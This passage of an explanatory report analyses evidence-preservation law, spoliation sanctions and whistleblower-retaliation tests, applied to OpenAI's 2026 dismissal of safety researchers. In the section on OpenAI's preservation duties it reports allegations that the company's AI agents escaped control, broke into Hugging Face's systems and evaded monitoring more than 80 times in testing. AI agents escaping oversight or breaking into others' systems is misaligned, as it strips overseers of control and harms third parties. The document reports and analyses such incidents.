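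4. **Did the loss harm the other side?** If so, the judge may do no more than is necessary to cure the harm, for example by letting both sides tell the jury about the missing messages. The rule leaves the judge to decide who must prove harm.
5. **Did the party intend to deprive an opponent of the data in the lawsuit?** Only then may the judge presume that the data were unfavourable to the party that lost them, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or end the case. A judge who finds intent need not find harm separately, but can still choose a milder remedy.

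The fifth question, about intent, matters most. Before 2015, some federal courts let juries assume that lost evidence would have hurt the party that lost it, even if that party had merely been careless. The committee rejected this approach because a careless person is as likely to lose helpful evidence as harmful evidence. People seldom admit intent, so judges infer it. In *Jones*, the appeals court listed the timing of the deletion, active steps to delete, and selective preservation as signs of intent.

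Another Judicature article, *Rule 37(e)* (2015), points out that the rule did not change the law on physical evidence. In California's federal courts, carelessness can therefore still support an adverse inference about a lost notebook, but not about a lost text message.

### WeRide v. Huang

In *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang* (2020), the US District Court for the Northern District of California imposed the most severe sanctions available. WeRide, a self-driving car company, had accused its former head of hardware, Kun Huang, of taking source code to a rival, AllRide. WeRide also sued AllRide and its former chief executive, Jing Wang.

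When AllRide set up its email in July 2018, it changed the server's default setting to delete everything after 90 days. It said this saved a few hundred dollars a month. WeRide sued on 29 November. Huang's lawyer sent an AllRide co-founder a hold notice soon afterwards, and three executives discussed it, but the company took no further action to preserve documents until May 2019, even though the court had ordered it in March not to destroy relevant records. The 90-day deletion continued until about 17 June.

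Because of the loss, AllRide could later collect only 85 to 582 emails per month from 15 custodians for July 2018 to February 2019, compared with 4,116 to 8,328 per month for March to August 2019. The missing emails included weekly reports from the period when AllRide's engineers built the car that had made WeRide suspicious.

AllRide also destroyed six individual email accounts, at least three of them after the lawsuit began. Until August or September 2019, it wiped the laptops of people who left as a matter of policy, including those of two engineers who may have worked on the disputed technology. An AI company is most likely to repeat the laptop mistake, because wiping them is ordinary security practice and the IT staff who do it may never hear about a lawsuit.

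In April 2019, after the court had ordered AllRide to keep its records, Wang suggested that staff try DingTalk, an app that can delete messages after people read them. Gibbons Law Alert's *Disappearing Act* notes that such apps may be appropriate in many business settings. The problem was that AllRide adopted one while under that order.

Huang agreed on 31 July 2018 to leave WeRide because he had been recruiting its staff. He then searched online for the consequences of such recruiting, and on 7 August he erased his company MacBook. He said he wanted to remove personal photographs and tax returns. That is a common and sometimes honest reason to wipe a work laptop, but his searches made it hard to argue that he hadn't thought about a lawsuit. According to the National Law Review's *Self-Driving Cars and Auto-Deletes*, the court found that he had tried to destroy evidence of his misdeeds and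 had also altered and deleted source code at AllRide.

Judge Edward Davila decided the case against Huang, Wang and AllRide without a trial on whether they had taken the code. He acknowledged that courts disagreed about how much proof such a sanction requires, and applied the lower standard, which is "more likely than not". eDiscovery Today's *Court Issues Terminating Sanctions Against Defendants for Multiple Spoliation Violations* (2020) reports that Wang did not officially become AllRide's chief executive until July 2019, but Davila found that he had been in a position of authority or control and that AllRide had acted as his agent. Executives who control a company's records can therefore be personally responsible for what the company deletes.

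### Google's chats and the agencies' warning

Google sent a hold notice after Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued it in 2020 over its Play app store. Its internal chat system still deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on. Google could have preserved the messages centrally, but it left each employee to decide which chats were relevant.

In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep these chats out of the lawsuit. He did not decide the case on that basis, but later told the jury it could infer that the lost messages were unfavourable to Google. In December 2023 the jury found for Epic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) repeated in an order that Google had wilfully failed to preserve relevant business messages.

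Judge Amit Mehta treated similar conduct differently in the government's case over Google's search business. In August 2024 he criticised the chat deletion but imposed no sanction, because a sanction would not have changed his ruling that Google had broken the law. A company can prevent this kind of loss by changing one setting, though it can't predict the penalty if it doesn't.

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department announced new wording for the letters and subpoenas they send in antitrust investigations, stating explicitly that the duty to preserve records covers workplace chat tools and disappearing messages. The agencies presented the wording as clarifying an existing duty, so that companies could no longer say they hadn't realised it covered apps like Signal. They also warned that failing to keep such messages could lead to obstruction charges.

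### Broken rules, civil sanctions and crimes

The same deletion can have three different consequences, and people often confuse them.

| | Breach of company policy | Civil sanction | Crime of obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The employer | A judge, sometimes with a jury | A jury, if prosecutors bring charges |
| What matters | The company's rules, and any law that limits dismissal | The five questions in Rule 37(e), in federal court | Intent to obstruct an official matter, with proof beyond reasonable doubt |
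| Worst outcome | Dismissal | Losing the lawsuit | Up to 20 years in prison under the main federal statute |
| Example | Discussing work on an unapproved app | Deleting a relevant chat after a hold notice | Wiping a laptop because the FBI is coming |

The main federal crime, under section 1519 of title 18 of the US Code, is knowingly destroying a record with intent to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The section also covers destruction in contemplation of an investigation that has not yet begun. A company's inquiry into a broken confidentiality rule is not a federal matter, but theft of trade secrets is a federal crime, so an employee who deletes files to keep them from the FBI can commit this offence before any investigation starts. An executive who deletes staff warnings to keep them from the FTC can also commit it.

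In California, a person commits a lesser offence by destroying something they know is about to become evidence in a trial or a legally authorised investigation.

### Four deletions and one hold notice

Suppose a safety researcher uses Signal to discuss the memo with a friend who works for an outside evaluator. On 2 February the researcher sets the chat to delete messages after a week. On 1 March a newspaper prints parts of the memo. On 2 March the company's lawyers tell the researcher in writing that the company may sue and that the researcher must keep all messages about the memo, including those on personal phones.

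Setting the timer on 2 February is probably innocent. No lawsuit was likely then, and Rule 37(e) does not apply to messages that disappeared before the duty to preserve them began. The answer changes if the researcher had already sent the memo to the newspaper and set the timer because they expected trouble, since they might then have foreseen a lawsuit a month before the company did. The timer could also break a company rule, whatever its purpose. A careful researcher would discuss work only on an approved app, or get written permission to use another.

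When the letter arrives on 2 March, the researcher's phone still holds about a week of messages. The researcher leaves the timer on, so all of them will be gone by about 9 March. This is probably a failure to take reasonable steps. A judge might treat it as carelessness, particularly if the researcher had no lawyer and the letter didn't mention automatic deletion. If the researcher knew the messages were disappearing and let it happen, the Google findings show that a judge can infer intent.

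Turning off Signal's timer affects only later messages, so the researcher still has to copy the existing ones that day or have a lawyer arrange a forensic image of the phone. They also have to record the old setting and when it changed. They can ask the friend to save the other copy.

Turning on automatic deletion after learning of an investigation is worse than leaving it on when it was already running. In *FTC v. Noland* (2021), executives switched to Signal and turned on automatic deletion after they learned that the FTC was investigating them. They removed the app shortly before an examiner was due to copy their phones. A federal judge in Arizona inferred that the lost messages were unfavourable to the executives.

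On 5 March the researcher deletes by hand a chat with a former colleague about the memo. This is by far the hardest of the four acts to defend, because the researcher had just read an instruction to keep such messages and then picked out one chat to delete. If the colleague still has a copy, Rule 37(e) may not apply, since nothing is lost. But the company can still discipline the researcher, and a jury that hears about the deletion may stop believing them. If they were trying to obstruct a federal investigation, the deletion would be a crime even if a copy survived. If they only wanted to hide an embarrassing joke, they should have kept the chat and told their lawyer, who could object to handing over anything private or irrelevant.

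The researcher leaves the company on 16 March and signs an exit agreement that requires them to delete all company files from personal devices. On 19 March they delete the files from a home computer. The company's instructions conflict, and a judge would find it harder to infer bad intent from a deletion the company required. The company probably has the original documents, but it may not have the data showing when the files reached the home computer and whether anyone forwarded them. Both sides could need that data as evidence.

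A careful person who received both instructions would have a lawyer tell the company that the files exist, ask it to settle the conflict in writing, and offer to have a neutral examiner copy the files before deleting them. The company should have prevented this conflict by adding an exception to the exit agreement for records under a litigation hold.

Deleting copied files is also different from deleting evidence of the copying. In its 2025 lawsuit against Xuechen Li, the engineer who left for OpenAI, xAI alleges that he copied confidential files to a personal device and then deleted his browser history and system logs. It also alleges that he renamed and compressed files before uploading them. Exit agreements wouldn't normally require those steps, so if xAI proves he took them, they would be much better evidence of concealment than deleting the files. Li's reasons matter as much as the timing.

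Public accounts of the Signal chats at OpenAI do not show when anyone turned on disappearing messages, so outsiders can't tell whether any timer in those chats resembles the one of 2 February or the one in *Noland*.

### Why companies cut access at notice

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers from Virginia, worked for Opexus, a company that hosted data for US government agencies. On 18 February 2025, Opexus fired both of them in a video meeting after discovering Sohaib's earlier conviction for computer crimes. It cut off Sohaib's network connection at about 4:50 p.m. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that the company forgot to cut off Muneeb's.

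The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) describes what prosecutors say happened next. At 4:55 Sohaib tried to connect and failed, while Muneeb succeeded. At 4:56 Muneeb locked other users out of a database and deleted it. At 4:59 he asked an AI tool how to clear the logs. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases, including investigation files and public records requests.

Some of the damage was permanent. The Record's *Twin brothers arrested* cites a Bloomberg report that certain agencies lost every public records request from 14 to 18 February. The narrow date range suggests that the agencies had older backups but no recent ones, though the report does not establish this.

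Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud on 15 April 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. Muneeb has since written from prison to try to withdraw the plea, Sims reports. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm, according to the department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. His sentencing was originally due on 9 September. The department's case page lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December, but not which brother it is for.

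Opexus needed to disable both accounts before the meeting began and to secure the laptops. According to the indictment, Muneeb copied 1,805 files from his laptop to a USB drive that evening, and three days later someone working with the brothers wiped both laptops by reinstalling the operating system. A company that fires people remotely should be able to lock their laptops remotely. It should suspend their accounts and keep the contents, since deleting an account can destroy evidence.

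The Opexus case doesn't justify cutting off access for everyone whom leak investigators want to question. The brothers had previous convictions for computer crimes, and Opexus had already decided to fire them. A safety researcher who suddenly loses access also loses the emails that could prove they had raised a warning earlier. If someone is merely on a list of possible leakers, the company can quietly copy their data and remove only their ability to delete it. If it has to suspend the account, it should tell the person's lawyer that it has kept the contents and explain how to request copies.

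### What OpenAI has to keep

OpenAI's duty to preserve records about the Hugging Face break-in probably began in July 2026. OpenAI says it learned about the attack from Hugging Face, and a company told that its software has broken into another firm's systems should expect a lawsuit or a government inquiry.

The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection inquiry that began that summer, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted records about safety incidents and safeguards. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served his own subpoena in October and sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. He is seeking court orders and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant.

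Each step widened the duty. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A hold limited to Hugging Face would therefore be too narrow. OpenAI needs to keep:

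- the agents' logs and the monitoring alerts for all the incidents;
- the settings of the test environments, and probably the model versions involved, so that an expert can rerun the tests;
- every version of the relevant safety policies, with dates;
- staff warnings and the replies to them;
- drafts of public statements about the incidents, and the messages in which staff discussed them.

Logs from hundreds of agents may take up a lot of storage, so OpenAI could reasonably ask the state to agree on which ones to keep, but it should do so before deleting anything.

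Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding information, saying it answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Withholding differs from spoliation, the destruction of evidence, because a court can order a company to produce a document it has kept. The opening allegations in the complaint do not accuse OpenAI of destroying records. After the October subpoena, a spokesperson said the company would provide information about the incident and its response. The lawsuit is in state court, so California's rules apply instead of Rule 37(e), but they also require parties to preserve evidence once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable.

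The government inquiries and the dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang involve some of the same records. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in, so his Slack messages and work laptop may contain evidence for California's case even if he never sues. OpenAI should also keep the rules it was writing for METR's visit, since both the state and Korbak may want to know what they required on a particular day. If OpenAI expected any of the three to challenge their dismissal, it had to keep the investigators' notes, any photographs of the phones, and the access log for the executive's email that Wang could see.

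The researchers' Signal messages are harder for OpenAI to preserve. Federal courts in California generally treat a document as under a company's control only if the company has a legal right to obtain it, and OpenAI may have no such right over a former employee's phone. It can ask the three in writing to keep their messages, and any of them who is considering a lawsuit is already required to do so.

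## Deciding on discipline, and testing a dismissal for retaliation

After investigators examine the evidence, someone has to decide whether the employee broke a rule and what the penalty should be. If the memo's author sent an evaluator a permitted summary through the wrong app, a warning would probably be enough. If the author sent page ten to a rival, few people would object to dismissal. The hardest cases involve an employee who broke a real rule and had also embarrassed the managers who now choose the penalty.

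A court hearing a retaliation claim has to decide why the company imposed the penalty, not whether the penalty was wise. An American company can usually dismiss an at-will employee over a trivial breach, but it can't dismiss someone over even a serious breach that it would have overlooked if that person had not made a protected disclosure. The result often depends on which side has to prove the company's reason.

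### Who has to prove what

American courts long handled most of these disputes with a three-step test from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The employee presents facts that suggest retaliation, the employer offers a lawful reason, and the employee must then prove that this reason is a pretext. At the second step, the employer needs only to produce admissible evidence that would allow a jury to accept its reason, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Supreme Court Clarifies Standards for Whistleblower Claims Under California Labor Code*. An employee who did break a rule will often fail at the last step, because the employer's stated reason is at least partly true.

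California adopted a different test for whistleblowers in 2003, in section 1102.6 of its Labor Code, but some courts kept using the old one. Wallen Lawson, a manager at the paint manufacturer PPG, lost his case that way. He said that PPG had dismissed him for reporting his supervisor's orders to mistint slow-selling paint so that the company could avoid buying it back from a retailer. A federal appeals court asked California's highest court which test applied. In 2022 the California Supreme Court, in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural*, chose section 1102.6, which has two steps:

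1. The employee must show that retaliation was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal.
2. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same "for legitimate, independent reasons".

Clear and convincing evidence means a high probability, according to the law firm AALRR's article *California Supreme Court Confirms Worker Friendly Evidentiary Standard for Whistleblower Retaliation Claims*. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60% chance that the memo contributed to its author's dismissal, and a 70% chance that the company would have dismissed the author anyway. Courts don't attach percentages to a "high probability", but 70% would probably fall short, so the author would win. Under the old test, the author might well lose, because the company's reason was genuine.

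An employer can still win when an employee's complaint contributed to the dismissal. In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), a California appeals court assumed that the employee's complaint had contributed, but ruled for the county because it had dismissed her for insubordination and dishonesty. In *Ververka v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2024), a jury found that an employee's reports had contributed to his removal but that the department would have removed him anyway. An appeals court held that this was a complete defence, so he recovered nothing.

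SB 53 uses the same two steps for covered employees of frontier developers, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act uses them for staff of public companies. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower has to prove that the protected report contributed to the employer's decision, but not that the employer meant to retaliate.

A newer California law, SB 497, helps some employees with the first step. Since January 2024, if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of protected activity, the court assumes retaliation until the employer produces evidence against it. This is called a *rebuttable presumption*.

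Accounts differ on whether the presumption covers whistleblowers. National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* (2023) lists section 1102.5 among the sections covered. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023), an analysis of the original bill, mentions only section 98.6 and the state's Equal Pay Act, and the enacted presumption appears in those two places. However, section 98.6 also forbids retaliation for conduct that section 1102.5 protects, so a whistleblower can probably use the presumption by suing under section 98.6. SB 53's protections are in a separate chapter that section 98.6 does not list, so someone who reports a catastrophic danger but no breach of law may not be able to use the presumption.

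### The evidence in the OpenAI dismissals

No court has heard a case about the dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. To claim retaliation, each would first have to identify a protected disclosure, and the public record does not establish one. A court would need to know what each person reported, to whom and when, but their own explanations are broad. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had spent months warning about losing the ability to monitor AI agents, according to his post in The Indian Express. Balesni wrote on X that the three had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interest, CBS News reported.

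If each of them did make a protected disclosure, the next question is whether the company dismissed them for it. People seldom admit to retaliating, so courts infer motive from the timing of the dismissal, who made the decision and what they knew, how the company treated similar cases, how clear the rule was, whether the company wrote down its reasons, and whether those reasons changed.

At first sight, the timing helps the researchers. The 90 days before the dismissals began in early July, so they include Balesni's August proposal on monitorability and nearly all of the work on the Hugging Face break-in. But The Information's story of 1 September gave OpenAI an ordinary reason to open an inquiry that month. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that it is not evidence of retaliation when an employer goes ahead with something it was already considering.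 It would help most to know when OpenAI first suspected each researcher and when someone first proposed dismissal, but OpenAI has published neither date. OpenAI left Wang with access to the executive's inbox for nearly a year, which makes its later concern look odd, but she opened the sensitive email in September, which could explain why it acted then.

A decision-maker who doesn't know about a disclosure can't be punishing it. The three had posted publicly, so most people at OpenAI could have known they were critics without knowing about a particular report. The head of safety told Korbak he had been dismissed, but no published account establishes who made the decision. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case on what lawyers call the *cat's paw* theory, the US Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor's report leads an unbiased executive to dismiss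 someone. A court would therefore want to know whether anyone who had argued with Korbak over METR's access influenced the inquiry.

OpenAI can answer that it hired Balesni and Korbak after they had led a well-known paper on monitorability, so it knew their views and wanted them. Its research leaders wrote that they had "championed their voices", in a statement reproduced by Financial Express. The company also kept working with outside evaluators. In October it announced a pilot it had run with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood, Hindustan Times reports. This is some evidence against a general hostility to outsiders, but weaker evidence about motive in September, because by October the company was under public pressure to show that it welcomed them.

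Past cases may be the most valuable evidence, but they are also the least public. If OpenAI had dismissed other people for discussing confidential work on Signal, including people who had never criticised it, it would be close to proving that it would have dismissed the researchers anyway. If it had only warned others, it would struggle to show this with high probability. The researchers can point out that OpenAI accused two of them of messaging an outsider and the third of reading an executive's email, yet dismissed all three at the same hour. They may argue that the link between them was their criticism over safety. The company can reply that all three came up in the same inquiry.

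OpenAI could cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 dismissal as proof that it has long treated unauthorised sharing as grounds for dismissal, while the researchers could cite it as an earlier case of the same abuse. Aschenbrenner said that he received an official HR warning for sending his security memo to the board, and that investigators later questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company, according to thezvi. Such questions would be much better evidence of a bad motive than the dismissal itself, because investigators don't need to ask about loyalty to find out who sent a document. No one has reported that investigators asked the three researchers anything similar. A judge would also have to decide whether the 2024 case was relevant. In *Sprint v. Mendelsohn* (2008), the US Supreme Court refused to set a general rule on evidence about how other employees were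 treated and said its relevance depends on the facts.

OpenAI's rules could have been both "clear", as the company insists, and unfinished, as Korbak and his colleagues maintain. OpenAI had banned unapproved communication channels in writing by January 2026, months before Korbak used Signal with Ryan Greenblatt. But a general rule may not have made clear what he could discuss with a contractor METR had hired to examine OpenAI's logs. OpenAI says it forgives good-faith mistakes, so it would have to explain why it judged Korbak's conduct to be something worse when his job was to talk to METR.

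California law doesn't generally require employers to give written reasons, so their absence in these cases does not prove retaliation. KJZZ quotes Balesni inviting the company to write to the three directly if it had specific concerns. *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998) gives a useful standard, though it concerned a man who claimed that his employer could dismiss him only for good cause. The California Supreme Court held that the employer did not have to prove the misconduct, only to reach an honest conclusion based on substantial evidence, after an inquiry that told him the accusation and let him respond. At-will employees can't demand this, but a company that skips it makes its decision look less honest, so the researchers would ask whether the rumoured "board-level memo" played any part.

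A change in the employer's explanation also counts as evidence of pretext if the versions conflict. In *Nidds v. Schindler Elevator* (1996), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to infer pretext from two compatible reasons. OpenAI has consistently said that the three mishandled sensitive information, and the further violations it added later don't contradict that. Its statements about Wang are harder to reconcile. The company's first statement, reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, referred to policies on "accessing and handling" information, but its spokeswoman later said that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox. The first statement covered all three people, so "accessing" might refer to something else, or to what Wang opened rather than her ability to open it.

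Korbak's account raises a similar problem. He says OpenAI told him in a meeting that he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR. But *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when the company gave Fortune its reasons, it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. An employer can't easily defend a dismissal with a reason that differs from the one it gave the employee. However, only Korbak has publicly described the meeting.

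In a lawsuit, the researchers could demand the investigators' report, the decision-makers' messages and records of how OpenAI has disciplined employees for using unapproved apps. OpenAI could demand whatever remains of the chats with Greenblatt. Either set of documents could matter more than all the evidence now public.

### The executive who opposed a product launch

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The product would have let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and that her departure had nothing to do with her concerns. She called the accusation "absolutely false", the radio station KFGO reported.

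A court would treat this stated reason differently from a breach of information rules. California requires employers to take reasonable steps to prevent and correct discrimination, so a company can't ignore a discrimination complaint merely because the accused executive has recently criticised a product. But such a complaint isn't necessarily sincere. Much would depend on whether the colleague complained before or after the executive objected to the launch, whether anyone who investigated had a stake in the product, and what penalty other executives had received for similar conduct.

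Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove that her dismissal was retaliation, and that this difficulty alone discourages other staff from speaking up. California's two-step test was meant to make proof easier, because she wouldn't have to disprove the discrimination complaint to show that her objection contributed to her dismissal. A larger obstacle may be that section 1102.5 would protect her only if she reasonably believed that the product would break a law. Erotica is also far from the mass-casualty risks that SB 53 covers. If she lacked that belief, OpenAI could have dismissed her purely for opposing the launch without breaking either law.

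### Employees who copy documents

An employee who expects a dispute may copy documents to prove their concern, and the company may then dismiss the employee for the copying. Courts must decide whether the copying was itself part of the protected activity. The best-known tests come from two discrimination cases, and other courts have borrowed from them in whistleblower disputes.

Joyce Quinlan, a human resources executive at Curtiss-Wright, believed that the company had promoted a less qualified man over her. She copied more than 1,800 pages of company documents and gave them to her lawyers. After she sued, she received the man's performance appraisal in the ordinary course of her work and gave them that too. When one of her lawyers used it to question him under oath, the company dismissed her for theft. The trial judge told the jury that the company could dismiss her for taking the appraisal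 but not for her lawyer's use of it in the lawsuit. In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), New Jersey's highest court restored the jury's verdict in her favour.

Kathy Niswander lost a similar case. She adjusted claims for Cincinnati Insurance and had joined a class action over unequal pay. When her lawyers asked for relevant documents, she had none about pay, so she sent them customers' claim files that she thought would remind her of times the company had retaliated against her. The company dismissed her for breaking its privacy policy. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), the federal appeals court that covers Ohio ruled for the company. The court said the law would have protected her if she had handed over relevant documents in response to a formal request in the lawsuit. But it found that these files had nothing to do with the pay claims and that she could have written notes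 to help her memory.

Judges in both cases weighed much the same things:

- **How the employee got the document.** A document that arrives in the course of someone's work is much easier to defend than one from a colleague's drawer.
- **Who received it.** Giving it to a lawyer is safer than giving it to co-workers or the press.
- **What it contained.** The court weighs its relevance to the complaint against the need to keep it confidential.
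- **Why the employee copied it.** In *Quinlan*, the employee needed a good reason for not simply describing the document to a lawyer, who could request it later.
- **What the company's policy forbade.** The *Quinlan* court also considered whether the company normally enforced the policy.

The *Niswander* court separately considered whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without breaking the policy. The New Jersey court added two broader considerations: the disruption to the employer's business, and the effect of its ruling on the balance between employers' rights and the purpose of the state's discrimination law. These give judges more room to protect an employee but make the outcome harder to predict.

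Neither decision binds a court in California, where the amount of copying has mattered a great deal. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers the state ruled against an employee who had copied about 11 gigabytes of data to support a fraud claim. It said that even if the law excused some copying by whistleblowers, it would not excuse taking so much so indiscriminately. The outcome was different for Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a San Diego bank who had copied records that he connected to suspected violations of law. In 2017 a federal judge refused to reject his whistleblowing defence before trial, and in 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million.

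Under these tests, the memo's author could probably defend giving the nine relevant pages to a lawyer. Including page ten would be riskier, and copying the whole project folder would be riskier still. An employee who wins an employment case could still be prosecuted. In *State v. Saavedra* (2015), New Jersey's highest court let prosecutors pursue a school board employee who had taken hundreds of documents for her lawsuit, although she could raise her reasons as a defence.

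Sometimes the company discovers the copying only after it has dismissed someone for another reason. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a secretary had copied financial documents to protect herself because she feared losing her job. The US Supreme Court let her continue her age discrimination claim. But if the employer proved that it would have dismissed her for the copying alone, she generally couldn't get her job back, and she could recover lost pay only up to the date it discovered the copying.

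The best-known AI example is Google's dismissal in February 2021 of Margaret Mitchell, who had founded and co-led its Ethical AI team. Her co-leader, Timnit Gebru, had left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said Gebru had resigned, but she said the company had fired her. In January 2021, Google locked Mitchell's account, saying the account had sent thousands of files to several outside accounts. According to news reports, she had been using automated scripts to search her messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru.

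Google dismissed Mitchell about a month later. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies and had removed confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

No court has applied either test to Mitchell. Opposing discrimination against a colleague is a protected activity, and searching her own messages would count in her favour. The number of files and the private data would count against her, as would the use of several outside accounts, unless those accounts were only her own or a lawyer's. If the reports are right, she used the scripts for a purpose connected with discrimination, but a script that collects thousands of files may take many unrelated ones. The number of irrelevant files would be central to the case, and Google's public statement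 did not establish it.

Employees are usually safest leaving the documents where they are. They can write down each document's title, date and location and give the list to a lawyer, who can demand that the company preserve the documents. This depends on the company obeying the demand, so it is less reliable for someone who has good reason to think the records will disappear.

### What to tell the employee and the public

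The privacy that OpenAI cited after the autumn dismissals can protect both the dismissed person and colleagues who gave evidence. The executive dismissed in January had to deny an accusation of discrimination in the national press, and a vaguer public explanation might have spared her that. A company that names a specific offence also risks a defamation claim if it is wrong. If the offence was revealing a secret, describing it in detail may confirm the secret to competitors.

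These are good reasons to limit what the public hears, but much weaker reasons for not telling the employee. Korbak's privacy doesn't suffer if OpenAI tells him which message it objects to. Security isn't much of an obstacle either, because a letter can identify a breach without repeating the secret. It could say, "On 14 August you sent version 3 of the safeguards memo to an outside researcher on Signal. Section 4 of the information policy, in force since 2 February, allows only company Slack." If even that is too sensitive, the company can show the letter to the employee's lawyer under a confidentiality agreement.

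An employer in California has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action even if the employee had not blown the whistle, and a precise explanation written on the day of the decision would be some of its best evidence. Lawyers may still advise against giving written reasons, because the employee will use them in court and anything the letter leaves out will look like a later invention. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer a broad phrase such as "breach of trust". But a company that has a good reason gains more from writing it down than one that has to find a reason afterwards, so a duty to give written reasons would discourage managers from acting on a grudge.

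Some jurisdictions require employers to give written reasons for a dismissal on request. In Minnesota, a dismissed employee who asks in writing within 15 working days must receive the truthful reason within ten working days, but can't sue for defamation over the statement. British employees with enough service can also demand written reasons, normally within 14 days. Either rule would have given Balesni, Korbak and Wang a specific accusation to answer, without requiring OpenAI to publish it.

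Staff and the public need less detail, but complete silence causes problems too. Wang wrote that colleagues were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit the three. A company can reduce rumours by stating whether it found the source of the original leak, whether the dismissed employees are suspects and whether anyone independent reviewed the decision. It can also tell the employees they are free to discuss the reasons they were given. According to thezvi, OpenAI needs to convince its staff that safety advocacy played no part in the dismissals. An outside review could help convince them even if the evidence has to stay private.

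### Who should review the decision

| Reviewer | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and human resources | They know how staff normally work and can decide quickly | They may be the people the employee criticised | Warnings and other minor penalties |
| Outside lawyers | They have experience with evidence and less stake in the dispute | Their client is the company, which may hire them again | Complicated facts, or suspicion of a senior executive |
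| Independent board committee | It can overrule the chief executive | Directors have little time and rely on others for information | Dismissal of anyone who has raised a serious safety concern |

Managers know about team practices that outsiders may miss. If half the team uses Signal, the manager probably knows, while an outside lawyer who reads only the policy may treat one person's use as exceptional. But a manager who has lost an argument with a researcher shouldn't choose that researcher's penalty. Someone outside the manager's chain of command should at least compare the proposed penalty with earlier cases.

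A company that hires a law firm can still set narrow terms and may keep an unwelcome report privileged. But in *Wellpoint Health Networks v. Superior Court* (1997), a California appeals court said that an employer can't rely on a lawyer's investigation in its defense and then refuse to disclose it. The firm should report to a board committee and have written authority to see the whole file.

OpenAI's investigation of Sam Altman shows why the process matters as well as the reviewer. After the board briefly removed him as chief executive in November 2023, an outside law firm investigated. He rejoined the board in March 2024, when the investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to share relevant information with the investigators. If that report is right,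 anyone with evidence against Altman had to trust that he would not find out who had provided it.

A board committee is probably the best choice to review a dismissal that might be retaliation, provided it has its own adviser and hears from the employee directly. Directors can be witnesses too, so the board member Balesni says he discussed his proposal with should not review his dismissal.

The committee also needs to know whether the employee has made a protected disclosure, which the people proposing the dismissal ideally don't know. If nobody checks, retaliation may go unnoticed. Managers could propose a dismissal without seeing the internal reports, while the committee sees both the reports and the disciplinary file. The committee should be able to block the dismissal, reduce the penalty or send the case back, but not add new grounds.

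All of this should happen before the dismissal takes effect, because reinstating someone is much harder than cancelling a proposed dismissal. If the company's secrets are at risk, the company can suspend the employee's access, keep them on full pay with any equity still vesting, and give the committee ten working days to decide.

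## What leak investigations do to employee trust

Colleagues of a dismissed researcher rarely see the evidence behind the dismissal. They know who has gone and what that person used to say, and they have to work out from this what they can safely do. If they can't tell whether the company punished a leak or a criticism, they have good reason to avoid anything that resembles either. After a leak from a meeting, executives also don't know which attendees they can still talk to.

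### Why each side needs the other's trust

A company has to show its researchers a new model design if it wants them to debate it. This openness works only while nobody shares the design outside the company, and the obvious response to a leak is to tell fewer people. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", which meant staff could discuss certain projects only with colleagues the company had given access to those projects.

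Safety staff are likely to lose access early, because they often need to see projects they aren't building. If the company in the memo example reacts to the newspaper story by cutting the number of people who can see its cyberattack tests from 200 to 15, the researcher who would have noticed the next weak safeguard may lose access. A well-meant leak can therefore prevent the leaker's colleagues from spotting a danger.

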